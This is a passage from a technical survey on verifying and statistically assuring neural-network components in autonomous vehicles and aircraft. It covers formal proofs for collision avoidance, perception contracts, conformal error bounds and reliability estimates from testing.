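Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied this kind of reasoning to the version of ACAS X for airliners, which uses a table of scores rather than a neural network to advise pilots to climb or descend. For each advisory, they derived a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory avoids a near collision. They assumed that both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course and that the pilot responds with at least a certain vertical acceleration after a limited delay. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a system that issues only advisories allowed by these regions never lets the aircraft get too close, however long it runs.

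Testing an advisory requires only arithmetic, because the proof already covers what happens after the advisory is issued. Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 points of the table. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3% of them were counterexamples, where the table gave an advisory outside its safe region although a safe one existed. The remaining 97.7% are not all safe, because they include points where no advisory could have helped.

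In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing and would have passed through the intruder's altitude early enough to avoid a collision. The table issues a "do not climb" advisory, the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide. The developers traced the fault mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing and began improving that part of the system.

The 2.3% is a share of table entries, not of flights, and some of those entries may be harmless. In the model, the pilot follows an advisory indefinitely, but the real system would often correct the advisory a few seconds later. The comparison also left out the points between table entries, where the system interpolates.

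*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) extends the approach to neural networks. It turns a set of actions proved safe into a property of the network's outputs, and a tool then checks whether that property holds throughout a continuous region of inputs. The safety proof then applies to any network that passes, with no time limit. On a vertical collision-avoidance system, the method proved the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. It also found an unsafe case in which a network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more and immediately afterward to descend at that rate.

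This is the most direct way for a proof about a component to make the whole system safe. But the output property has to come from an analysis of the loop, and neither "advise a turn" nor "stay close to the training data" comes from one.

### From the model to the real vehicle

All of these results concern a mathematical model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a rule for when a result carries over to a real machine:

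model-level guarantee + true assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee.

The model-level guarantee concerns the model and whatever the engineers used at design time, such as training data. The operational guarantee concerns the real machine in its real surroundings. If any of the assumptions connecting the two guarantees is false, the proof is still correct but doesn't support any conclusion about the machine.

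Under this rule, a counterexample carries over to a real aircraft more easily than a proof does. Bak and Tran's safety proof applies only if every one of their ideal assumptions holds, and real sensors are never perfect. A counterexample requires only an encounter that could happen. Since intruders do fly straight and sensors are sometimes nearly exact, the failures they found are more direct evidence that the prototype is unsafe than their proof is that it is safe.

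Changing one assumption can reverse a safety verdict, as results from Sasaki and colleagues show. In a vertical collision-avoidance task, an aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 ft/s, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations when following an advisory. Sasaki and colleagues report that the system is safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and unsafe if the pilot always picks the worst. On a pendulum task, three tools proved that the controller works when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the command as changing continuously, and the same controller failed under that assumption.

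Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each with one or more types. Safety was the most common guarantee. Among the assumptions, 53.8% of the labels concerned the model, such as its structure or accuracy. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, even though missed obstacles and late detections are obvious ways for a vehicle to fail. Assumptions specific to neural networks, such as a limit on how quickly the output can change, were rare, and most papers treated the network like any other mathematical function. Many safety guarantees also held only for particular starting states.

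These figures describe how researchers write papers, and may not reflect what engineers check in deployed systems. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms probably favoured work on modelling and that authors may omit assumptions to save space. They may also have labelled some assumptions about sensors or networks as general modelling assumptions. But a reader who wants to use a guarantee cannot test an assumption that the paper leaves out. Li and colleagues recommend stating limits on noise, delay and missing measurements, and reporting how the result changes as these problems get worse.

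In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues assume that parts will sometimes fail, for example when an overloaded processor delivers a command too late. They measure how far such faults can push the whole system from its ideal path, or how much the faults enlarge its reachable set. Under this approach, a component can break its own specification without making the system unsafe.

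The lane example shows how this works. Suppose the car repeats the last sideways movement whenever the network misses its deadline. A car that starts 1 m from the centre and applies the same command n times in a row is then at most

|1 − 0.5n| + 0.1n

metres from the centre. That is 0.6 m for n = 1, 0.2 m for n = 2 and 0.8 m for n = 3, but 1.4 m for n = 4. The car therefore stays in its lane if the network misses two deadlines in a row, but may leave it after three. "Every command arrives on time" is an assumption that a busy computer will sometimes violate. Engineers can replace it with "the network never misses more than two deadlines in a row", which is easier to meet and which the car can check while driving.

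## How are bounds set for components that read images?

The ACAS Xu networks take a few numbers as input, and simple geometry links those numbers to the positions of the two aircraft. A camera has no such formula. One step of a camera-guided loop is

x_{t+1} = f( x_t, g( h( s(x_t, e) ) ) ).

Here x_t is the vehicle's true state, and e stands for the light, the weather and everything else that affects the picture. The camera s produces an image, the network h turns it into an estimate, the controller g chooses a command, and f describes how the vehicle moves. Engineers can write down f and g, and they have the weights of h. But nobody has a formula for s, so a verification tool has no exact input region to work on. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that trying to prove anything mathematically about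 s makes no sense.

A norm ball around a known image only partly avoids the difficulty of setting bounds for image inputs. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues compute how far a network's estimate can move when the pixels change by a limited amount, then check whether the vehicle stays safe. They assume that the estimate is exact when the image is undisturbed. Their method could include the network's error on undisturbed images, given a limit on that error, but they consider such a limit very hard to derive.

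### Replacing the camera with a model

Some researchers replace the camera with a model so that closed-loop tools apply again. The model can come from geometry. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides a scene into objects, moves each one as the state changes, and computes upper and lower limits on every pixel's value. The method handles simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives error limits for a camera looking at a known flat target, and *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) covers all six dimensions of position and orientation.

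A second network can also learn to generate the image for a given state, as in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025). Such generators usually take additional numbers that vary the image but have no physical meaning. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a verifier must allow a wide range for these numbers, which makes the set of images far too large. The model in that paper leaves them out and generates exactly one image per state. This makes verification easier, but a real camera records different images from the same position at noon and at dusk.

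Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, object more broadly that verification tools struggle with models that work pixel by pixel, and that it is unclear how well a learned model represents the real world.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids pixels by treating the camera and the network as a single unit. It is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

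- Conformance: for every state and every condition in the stated ranges, the component's actual estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe, for example by never leaving an invariant set, even if the estimate at each step is the worst one in M(x).

If both hold, the real vehicle is safe.

The lane example from the previous section shows how this works. The car is x metres to the right of the centre and must stay within 1 m of it. The network estimates the offset as z and the controller moves the car 0.5z to the left, so the next offset is x − 0.5z. This is between −1 and 1 exactly when

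2x − 2 ≤ z ≤ 2x + 2.

At the centre of the lane, the estimate can safely be wrong by up to 2 m in either direction. At the right-hand limit, where x = 1, it can safely be anything from 0 to 4 m. An overestimate of 3 m is harmless there, but an underestimate of more than 1 m takes the car out of its lane. A single error limit for the whole lane would therefore have to be 1 m.

Proving correctness took one line of algebra and no images. Conformance must hold for every image the camera could take, from any position and in any permitted weather, so engineers usually have to test it on samples.

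Hsieh and colleagues, who developed the idea, applied it to a simulated electric vehicle that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. They divided the vehicle's states into cells and built a contract for each cell. They first fitted a linear relation between the true and estimated values, which captures any consistent bias in the network. Then they used an optimiser to find how far the estimate could be from the fitted value before it broke the safety requirement, and set the permitted distance just below that. They replaced the camera and network with the contract in the controller's code, and checked the whole program with CBMC, a program-analysis tool.

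In some conditions, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell within the contract, but in parts of the state space the match was poor. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to their strict safety requirement that the car's tracking error never grow. In the lane example, a similar rule would be |x − 0.5z| ≤ |x|. It would allow only estimates from 0 to 0.4 m for a car 0.1 m to the right of the centre, and no error for a car exactly at the centre. Many estimates that violate such a contract would do no harm. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the percentage as a probability of safety, because the mix of states and conditions in the test may differ from the mix on the road.

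### Landing by camera

Li and colleagues used contracts to find the lighting conditions in which a prototype landing system is safe. In their simulation, the aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point. A network locates key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway.

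Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It samples states and lighting conditions, runs the perception system on the simulated images, and fits M(x) so that it contains a chosen share of the estimates.
2. It computes the reachable set of the aircraft when the estimates can be anything in M(x).
3. If part of that set lies outside the boxes, it splits the starting region, discards lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, and starts again.

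For one starting region, the algorithm reached a proof after 12 rounds, and the lighting conditions that remained formed an irregular shape. When the sun was 0.25 to 0.4 radians from the direction of the runway, the system failed in nearly normal ambient light because glare hid the key points, but it worked in dimmer ambient light. For another starting region, the algorithm found a combination of positions and light in which all 30 simulated landings failed.

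Simulations agreed with the proof. All 30 landings in the permitted light stayed inside the boxes, while 8 of 10 in the discarded light did not. But the proof doesn't fully explain these successes, because it assumes that every estimate meets the contract. The contract held for 92.4% of the sampled images and for 98.6% of the roughly 30,000 images from the 30 landings, so about 14 estimates per landing violated it. The system evidently tolerates occasional bad estimates, but how many is unknown. Thirty successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

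In a second test, a drone flew through a series of gates in fog and poor light. The contract held for only 72.4% of the samples, but all 20 simulated flights in the permitted conditions were safe. In other conditions, 19 of 20 flights failed.

### Error limits for a whole journey

Waite and colleagues give a guarantee that covers a whole journey rather than a single image. They divide the vehicle's states into M regions, because a camera may be more accurate in some places than in others. For each recorded journey, they note the largest error in each region. They then use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set an error limit for each region. A new journey exceeds each limit with probability at most α/M. These probabilities add up to at most α, so the journey stays within every limit with probability at least 1 − α. A reachability tool treats the limits as worst-case errors, and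 its result holds with the same probability.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method and tested it on Mountain Car. In this simulated task, a weak car has to roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from blurred images. They compared their limits with limits that vary over time, at 95% confidence:

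| Error limits | Total width of the reachable sets | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Varying over time (best result) | 5.508 | 48 hours |
| Two regions | 9.845 | 116 hours |
| Four regions | 5.266 | 107 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.360 | 256 hours |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller, but verification took five times as long. When a reachable set crosses the border between two regions, the tool has to follow each part separately.

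The 95% guarantee applies to new journeys from the same distribution as the recorded ones, with the same controller. Geng and colleagues added blur that was not in the network's training data, but they added it to both the calibration and test journeys. The guarantee therefore covers that blur but not, for example, fog that was absent from the calibration journeys.

### The weakest assumption

Researchers at NASA, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing left the network out of their analysis and asked which estimates the rest of the system needs, rather than measuring the network's errors. Their system uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and point within 35 degrees of its direction.

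Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance into three bands and the heading into three. They modelled the controller, which can go straight, turn left or turn right, together with the aircraft's response, and placed no limits on the estimates. An algorithm then removed every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. The remaining sequences, which are all those that keep the modelled aircraft safe, form the weakest assumption. A network is safe in this system if and only if it produces no other sequences.

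In the lane example, 2x − 2 ≤ z ≤ 2x + 2 is the weakest assumption under which the car stays in its lane. A perception contract has to fit within these bounds and still contain the network's actual estimates.

The result also shows which mistakes matter. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing to the right. The network is allowed to misreport either the position as the middle band or the heading as straight ahead, because the controller still turns left. Both mistakes at once are not allowed, because the controller would then go straight. Developers can test the network against rules like this, which are more lenient than requiring the right answer every time.

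The algorithm also scaled well. With three distance bands, the assumption had 7 states and the model of the controller and aircraft had 99. With 101 bands, they had 301 and 92,709 states, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

#### Using the assumption as a monitor

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking it during operation. The aircraft's true position is unknown then, so they computed a second version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. A monitor follows the sequence of estimates and stops the aircraft before it acts on one that this version forbids. They call the resulting safety guarantee strong because it requires no assumption about the network's accuracy.

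However, the guarantee depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. In the three-band version, the aircraft starts in a known position and each command has exactly one effect, so the monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading the aircraft can reach. In effect, the monitor tracks the aircraft's position by counting its turns. A gust of wind or a slipping tyre would move the real aircraft without a command, making the count wrong.

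The monitor may also intervene too often. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a stop approaches 1 the longer the aircraft taxis, though more slowly with a more accurate network. Stopping is usually safe for an aircraft on a taxiway, but not for a car on a motorway.

### Probabilities in changing light

To find the probability of an accident, which the weakest assumption does not provide, analysts can replace the camera and network with a probabilistic abstraction. This is a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state. Analysts build it by running the network on labelled images and counting how often each estimate occurs for each state. Combining the table with the models of the controller and aircraft gives a Markov chain, a system in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next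 one. Existing tools can then compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes an early version for TaxiNet, whose average errors were about 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees. It used one table for all 11,108 images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that this hid a large difference. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore made a table for each kind of light and calculated the worst-case probability of a violation over two periods of 20 steps, for an aircraft that starts straight on the centreline with at least 90% probability:

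| Light in the two periods | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

An operator who relied on the single table would overestimate the risk tenfold by day and greatly underestimate it in the dark. Applied to a simulated racing car, the same method gave a 6.9% chance of failure on a track with four right turns and a 33.8% chance on a track with four left turns.

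Watson and colleagues also derived a bound that holds when nobody knows in which order the light will change. They look for a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's starting states that has two properties. From any start that satisfies it, the probability of failure in one period is at most ε in either kind of light. The aircraft that do not fail must also satisfy the condition at the end of the period, so the argument can start again. After k periods, the probability of failure is then at most

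1 − (1 − ε)^k.

The proof for TaxiNet uses ε = 0.306. The bound is 52% after two periods and 97% after ten, so it soon stops being useful. If only bright light is considered, ε can be 0.01, and the bound after ten periods is just under 10%.

Watson and colleagues advise treating the probabilities with caution because their models are so simplified. The models may underestimate the risk because the Markov chain draws a new error at every step, whereas a skid mark can stay in view for many images and cause the same error each time. Repeated errors in one direction push an aircraft off course faster than errors that partly cancel out.

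### Correcting estimates at run time

A contract gives the permitted estimates for a known true state. A moving vehicle has the reverse problem, since it has an estimate and needs to know the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract backwards. For an estimate y, they take the preimage

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) },

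which is the set of true states that could have produced y. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. For example, if the camera reports a car 40 m ahead and the true distance could be anything from 30 to 45 m, the controller assumes 30 m.

Miao and colleagues tested this correction on cruise control with lane keeping in the driving simulator CARLA. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With the real perception networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 (73%) of those 45 safe. Where it worked, journeys took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

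In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the computed set, so the safety proof did not apply. Miao and colleagues had trained another network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states to predict the set, rather than deriving it from a proved contract. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The 73% also combines very different results from three steering controllers. On the same roads and in the same weather, the correction made 6 of 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and all 15 with the third. This may be because each controller takes the car through different states, some of which were rare in the training data. If so, a team that changes its controller would need to test conformance again, even if it keeps the same camera and perception networks.

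The method also needs states to be ranked by risk, so that any command that is safe for one state is safe for all less risky ones. This is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, because braking hard enough for a 30 m gap is also safe at 45 m. It can fail for the position in the lane. Suppose the car could be anywhere from 0.8 m left of the centre to 0.9 m right of it. The riskiest state is 0.9 m to the right, so the controller from the lane example moves the car 0.45 m to the left. If the car was actually 0.8 m left of the centre, it ends up 1.25 m to the left and out of its lane.

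### What each approach has to assume

| Approach | Weather and light | Simulator or model | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the camera | Only what the model can draw | The proof depends on the camera model | Needed if the camera model is learned |
| Perception contract | A stated range, tested by sampling | Vehicle model; simulated images in most tests | Images with known true states |
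| Error limits for whole journeys | The same mix as in the recorded journeys | Vehicle model | Complete journeys with known true states |
| Weakest assumption | None | Vehicle model only | None |
| Probabilistic abstraction | A few named conditions, in any order | Vehicle model | Images for every state in every condition |
| Run-time correction | Conditions like those in the training data | Vehicle model; simulated images in the tests | Estimates paired with true states |

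Much of this work uses simulators, mainly because they label every image with the true state. On a real vehicle, a more accurate sensor has to measure that state, and Hsieh and colleagues suggest GPS. The conformance figures for lane keeping, landing, drone racing and cruise control all come from simulated images, so they measure how well the networks perform in rendered glare and fog.

Deriving the weakest assumption requires no images, but checking whether a network satisfies it does. The assumption can still show where real labelled images are worth their cost. In the lane example, the car can tolerate an error of 2 m at the centre but only 1 m at the edge, in the dangerous direction. A test team with a limited budget should therefore collect more of its images near the edge, where ordinary driving provides the fewest.

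## What can be guaranteed statistically when no proof is available?

For most components that read images, engineers can show only that the component worked in a finite number of trials. They can use statistics to turn these results into a claim about future use if the trials resemble that use. Engineers describe the use with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in service. The probability of failure on demand depends on both this profile and the component. A landing aid that fails only at dusk is therefore more likely to fail for an airline that lands in the evening than for one that lands at noon.

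Engineers also have to decide what counts as a demand, which could be an image, a landing or an hour of driving. A low failure rate per image can still mean frequent failures. A network that fails on one image in a million and processes 20 images per second fails about once every 14 hours.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n successes, set this chance to 5%:

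(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a component completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is 6.9/n. A single failure among the n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

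The trials must follow the operational profile, and somebody must be able to recognise a failure. The software must also stay the same across all trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a condition for any reliability claim based on testing, so the number of trials, n, goes back to zero when the network is retrained.

Independence is harder to achieve, because a network that misreads one image will probably misread the next. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model with a second unknown, the probability Λ that a failure follows a failure. In this model, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − Λ), and the bound becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − Λ)). If Λ is 0.9, engineers need ten times as many trials to support the same claim. Thirty thousand images from 30 landings therefore support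 a much weaker claim than 30,000 separate trials would.

A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per 10⁹ flight hours. By the same formula, engineers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000. Ten thousand computers that each simulate flight at 100 times real speed could finish in 125 days, but the result would bound only the failure rate in the simulator.

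### Evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods use what engineers know about a system before the first trial. The engineers may have data from earlier vehicles, a proof about one part or a backup that covers some failures. They express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results.

The choice of prior matters a great deal when the tests produce no failures. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives the same 3 × 10⁹ hours as before. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9 × 10⁹ hours with no additional knowledge of the aircraft. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) objects that Jeffreys' prior puts more weight near zero than a flat one, which conflicts with the principle of treating all values alike when nothing is known.

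*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid such hidden assumptions. Assessors state only what they can justify, for example that they are 90% confident the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. Let θ be the assessors' confidence that the rate is at most ε, let b be the rate they want to demonstrate and T the number of hours without failure. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, so the confidence after testing is

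θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT)).

With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and b = 10⁻⁹, reaching 95% confidence takes 830 million hours of testing, which is less than a third of the original figure but still about 95,000 years. A test of a million hours raises the confidence only from 90% to 90.008%. With θ = 0.5, reaching 95% takes 3.3 billion hours, so weak prior knowledge does not shorten the test.

The method is more useful for less demanding targets. If the target is 10⁻⁴ per hour and the assessors are 90% confident of 10⁻⁵, they need 8,300 test hours instead of 30,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. But at 10⁻⁹, nearly all the confidence comes from the prior evidence, so a regulator would have to examine that evidence rather than the test hours.

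### Conformal prediction

A failure rate describes how often a component breaks a fixed limit. Conformal prediction works the other way round. Engineers choose how often they will tolerate an error beyond the limit, and the method finds the limit from data. Take the braking car from earlier, whose network must not overestimate the distance to an obstacle by too much, and a tolerated miss rate of 5%:

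1. Collect 99 new cases that played no part in training, each from a separate drive, and record the overestimate in each.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.95, rounding up if necessary. The result is 95.
4. Use the 95th smallest error as the limit.

If that error is 4.1 m, the next overestimate is at most 4.1 m with a probability of at least 95%. If the next case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the limit only if it takes one of the top five. This holds for any network and any error distribution. At 20 m/s the car needs 43.3 m to stop, so it should brake when the estimate falls to 47.4 m.

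The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 drives that the engineers might have collected. A set with unusually small errors produces a limit that is too low. For about one set in 40, the true miss rate is above 10%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that their own limit has a miss rate below 5% can use the 98th smallest error instead. If they use the largest of the 99, they have 95% confidence in a miss rate below about 3%, which is the same as the zero-failure bound.

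#### A hundred steps in a row

A car that receives ten estimates a second gets 100 in ten seconds. If each has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, there will be an average of five misses in that time. The probability of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step, so the simplest way to keep it at or below 5% is to limit the miss rate at each step to 5%/100 = 0.05%.

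With 99 drives, step 3 now requires the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist. That rank exists only if (n + 1) × 0.0005 is at least 1, so n must be at least 1,999. Even then, the limit at each step is the largest error in 1,999 drives, and one bad image can make that limit useless.

Engineers can avoid this by recording only the largest error in each drive. With one number per drive, 99 drives are enough for a 5% miss rate over the whole ten seconds. But every step then gets the same limit, including steps where the network is very accurate. The regional limits of Waite and colleagues lie between the two methods. With seven regions, an overall miss rate of 5% requires at least 139 drives.

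#### When the data change

All of this assumes that future cases are exchangeable with the calibration data, which means that reordering the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. If the distribution shifts, the counting argument fails, and the calculation does not show that it has failed.

Suppose the network exceeds its limit in 3% of clear scenes and 43% of foggy ones, and 5% of the calibration scenes are foggy. The overall miss rate is then 5%, as intended, but it rises in a foggier region, just as the runway detector's failure rate rose in a wetter one. Even where 5% of scenes are foggy, a driver in fog faces a 43% miss rate, because the 5% miss rate is an average over clear and foggy scenes.

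Engineers can also cause a shift. If they use the 4.1 m limit to make the car brake earlier, the camera will see obstacles from different distances than it did during calibration, so they need calibration data from new drives with the new controller.

### Separate figures for separate situations

One way to handle a changing mixture of situations is to estimate the failure rate in each one and combine the results afterwards. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into combinations of conditions, such as fog at dusk, and count successes r and failures s in each. The counts often come from a component running in shadow mode, where its outputs have no effect on the vehicle. The estimated success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A separate uncertainty score, 2/(r + s + 2), shrinks as data accumulate. If the vehicle assigns only an 80% probability to being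 in fog, the observation adds 0.8 to the fog count, and the remaining 0.2 is divided among the other situations.

Herd and colleagues tested the method on a YOLOv12 object detector with 10,000 road images. These are some of the results for detecting people:

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
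| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The single figure for all images does not show the collapse in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the results for each situation, weighted by how often it occurs, they got the same 0.653 but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the calculation now accounted for how little data some situations had.

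These figures are estimates, not bounds. A standard 95% interval for 5 successes out of 22 is about 8% to 45%, so the detector is very probably worse in fog than in clear weather. But the 22 cases are people, not images, and several may come from the same picture. The estimated rate in fog also depends on the prior, with an optimistic prior giving 0.283 and a pessimistic one 0.217. A missed pedestrian in the distance also counts the same as one directly in front of the car.

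As with the cells that EASA suggests for checking training data, the number of situations grows quickly with each added condition, and many will have no data. Old observations keep their full weight even if the detector's performance has since drifted, and the method cannot cover conditions missing from the list.

### Proofs for some conditions, tests for the rest

Engineers can also run fewer trials by proving part of the claim. In the emergency braking system that Vin and colleagues studied with ScenicProver, the sensor makers' guarantees cover wide vehicles in clear weather. These conditions make up 35% of the simulated scenes, so the tool spends all its simulation time on the other 65%.

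After eight hours of simulation, this approach showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing all conditions together for eight hours gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, and this approach gave a better bound than that after only fifteen minutes. One percentage point of the gap between 94.59% and 100% comes from the brakes, which Vin and colleagues assumed to be 99% reliable.

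The underlying counts give reason to doubt the improvement. When the tests covered all conditions, the perception system's error exceeded 0.1 m in 6.1% of completed runs. In the combined analysis, it did so in 5.4% of runs under the harder conditions, or about 3.6% of runs overall if it never does so under the easier conditions. The difference between 6.1% and 3.6% is too large to be chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes break the guarantees that the analysis assumed, in which case the improved bound would be wrong.

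The second case study has no such conflict. A drone has to fly along a wall in wind without coming within 1 m of the wall or the ground. All 1,752 flights simulated in eight hours succeeded, which gives a success probability of at least 99.61% with 99.9% confidence (the bound on the failure probability is 6.9/1,752, or 0.39%). With a proof covering the 53% of scenes that have good satellite reception and moderate wind, the same simulation time was equivalent to 3,718 flights, and the bound rose to 99.81%. Vin and colleagues had Claude Code write the drone proofs in a few minutes, while the handwritten proofs for the car took a long time. The proof checker Lean verified both sets of proofs. The bounds apply to the simulated systems and do not account for differences between simulation and reality.

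### Adding up failure rates across the input space

Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the idea of separate rates at a much finer scale. Their reliability model estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same label.
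2. Estimate from operational data how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
3. Sample inputs inside each cell and measure how often the network misclassifies them.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

The first test of this method used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. A plain average over the cells gave an error rate of 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often it is used raised the rate to 0.49%, because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle, where most of the points are. The model's upper limit, at 97.5% confidence, was barely above the weighted estimate.

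However, the error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%. If the test points follow the same operational profile, this rate estimates the same probability directly, and the model's upper limit is far too low. A likely cause is that, in cells without data, the model treats the network's majority answer as the correct label, so it counts no errors in a cell that the network gets entirely wrong.

Images cannot be divided into cells because there would be too many cells. Dong and colleagues instead compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile for those numbers, and test small neighbourhoods around a random sample of real images. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Their analysis of possible accidents linked misclassification to the risk of coming too close to an object,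 so they would be able to derive an acceptable error rate for the network from a safety target for the vehicle. They could not set that target because nobody had collected accident rates for human divers and remote operators to compare with.

Training on deliberately altered images lowered the estimated failure rate for the underwater vehicle. But on a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can cancel the gain in robustness and make the component less reliable.

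### Searching for the boundary

Random trials mostly cover ordinary conditions, where nothing goes wrong. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE, a method that searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. It searches over both driving scenarios and the component's behaviour in them, because whether an error is harmful depends on the scenario. For example, mistaking an animal for a pedestrian is harmless if the car stops.

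The two searches run side by side. One population contains scenarios, each specifying the weather, road and traffic, and the other contains sequences of component behaviour. The algorithm pairs members of the two populations, simulates each pair, and scores every member by how close its pairs come to the boundary. It then combines and alters the best members to make the next generation. Because pedestrians in the simulator move at random and small differences can change the outcome, no region is completely safe or unsafe. The boundary is therefore where the estimated probability of a violation reaches a chosen threshold.

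Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. MLCSHE found significantly more distinct boundary regions than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm, and found them faster. The advantage depends on how close to the boundary a region must be to count, and they claim it only for reasonable settings of that threshold. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) compares the methods at several such settings.

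The search provides no bound, because it can miss parts of the boundary and, by design, does not account for how often each scenario occurs. Engineers can still use its results to decide which situations to count separately or test with more trials.

### Is a statistical guarantee the realistic aim?

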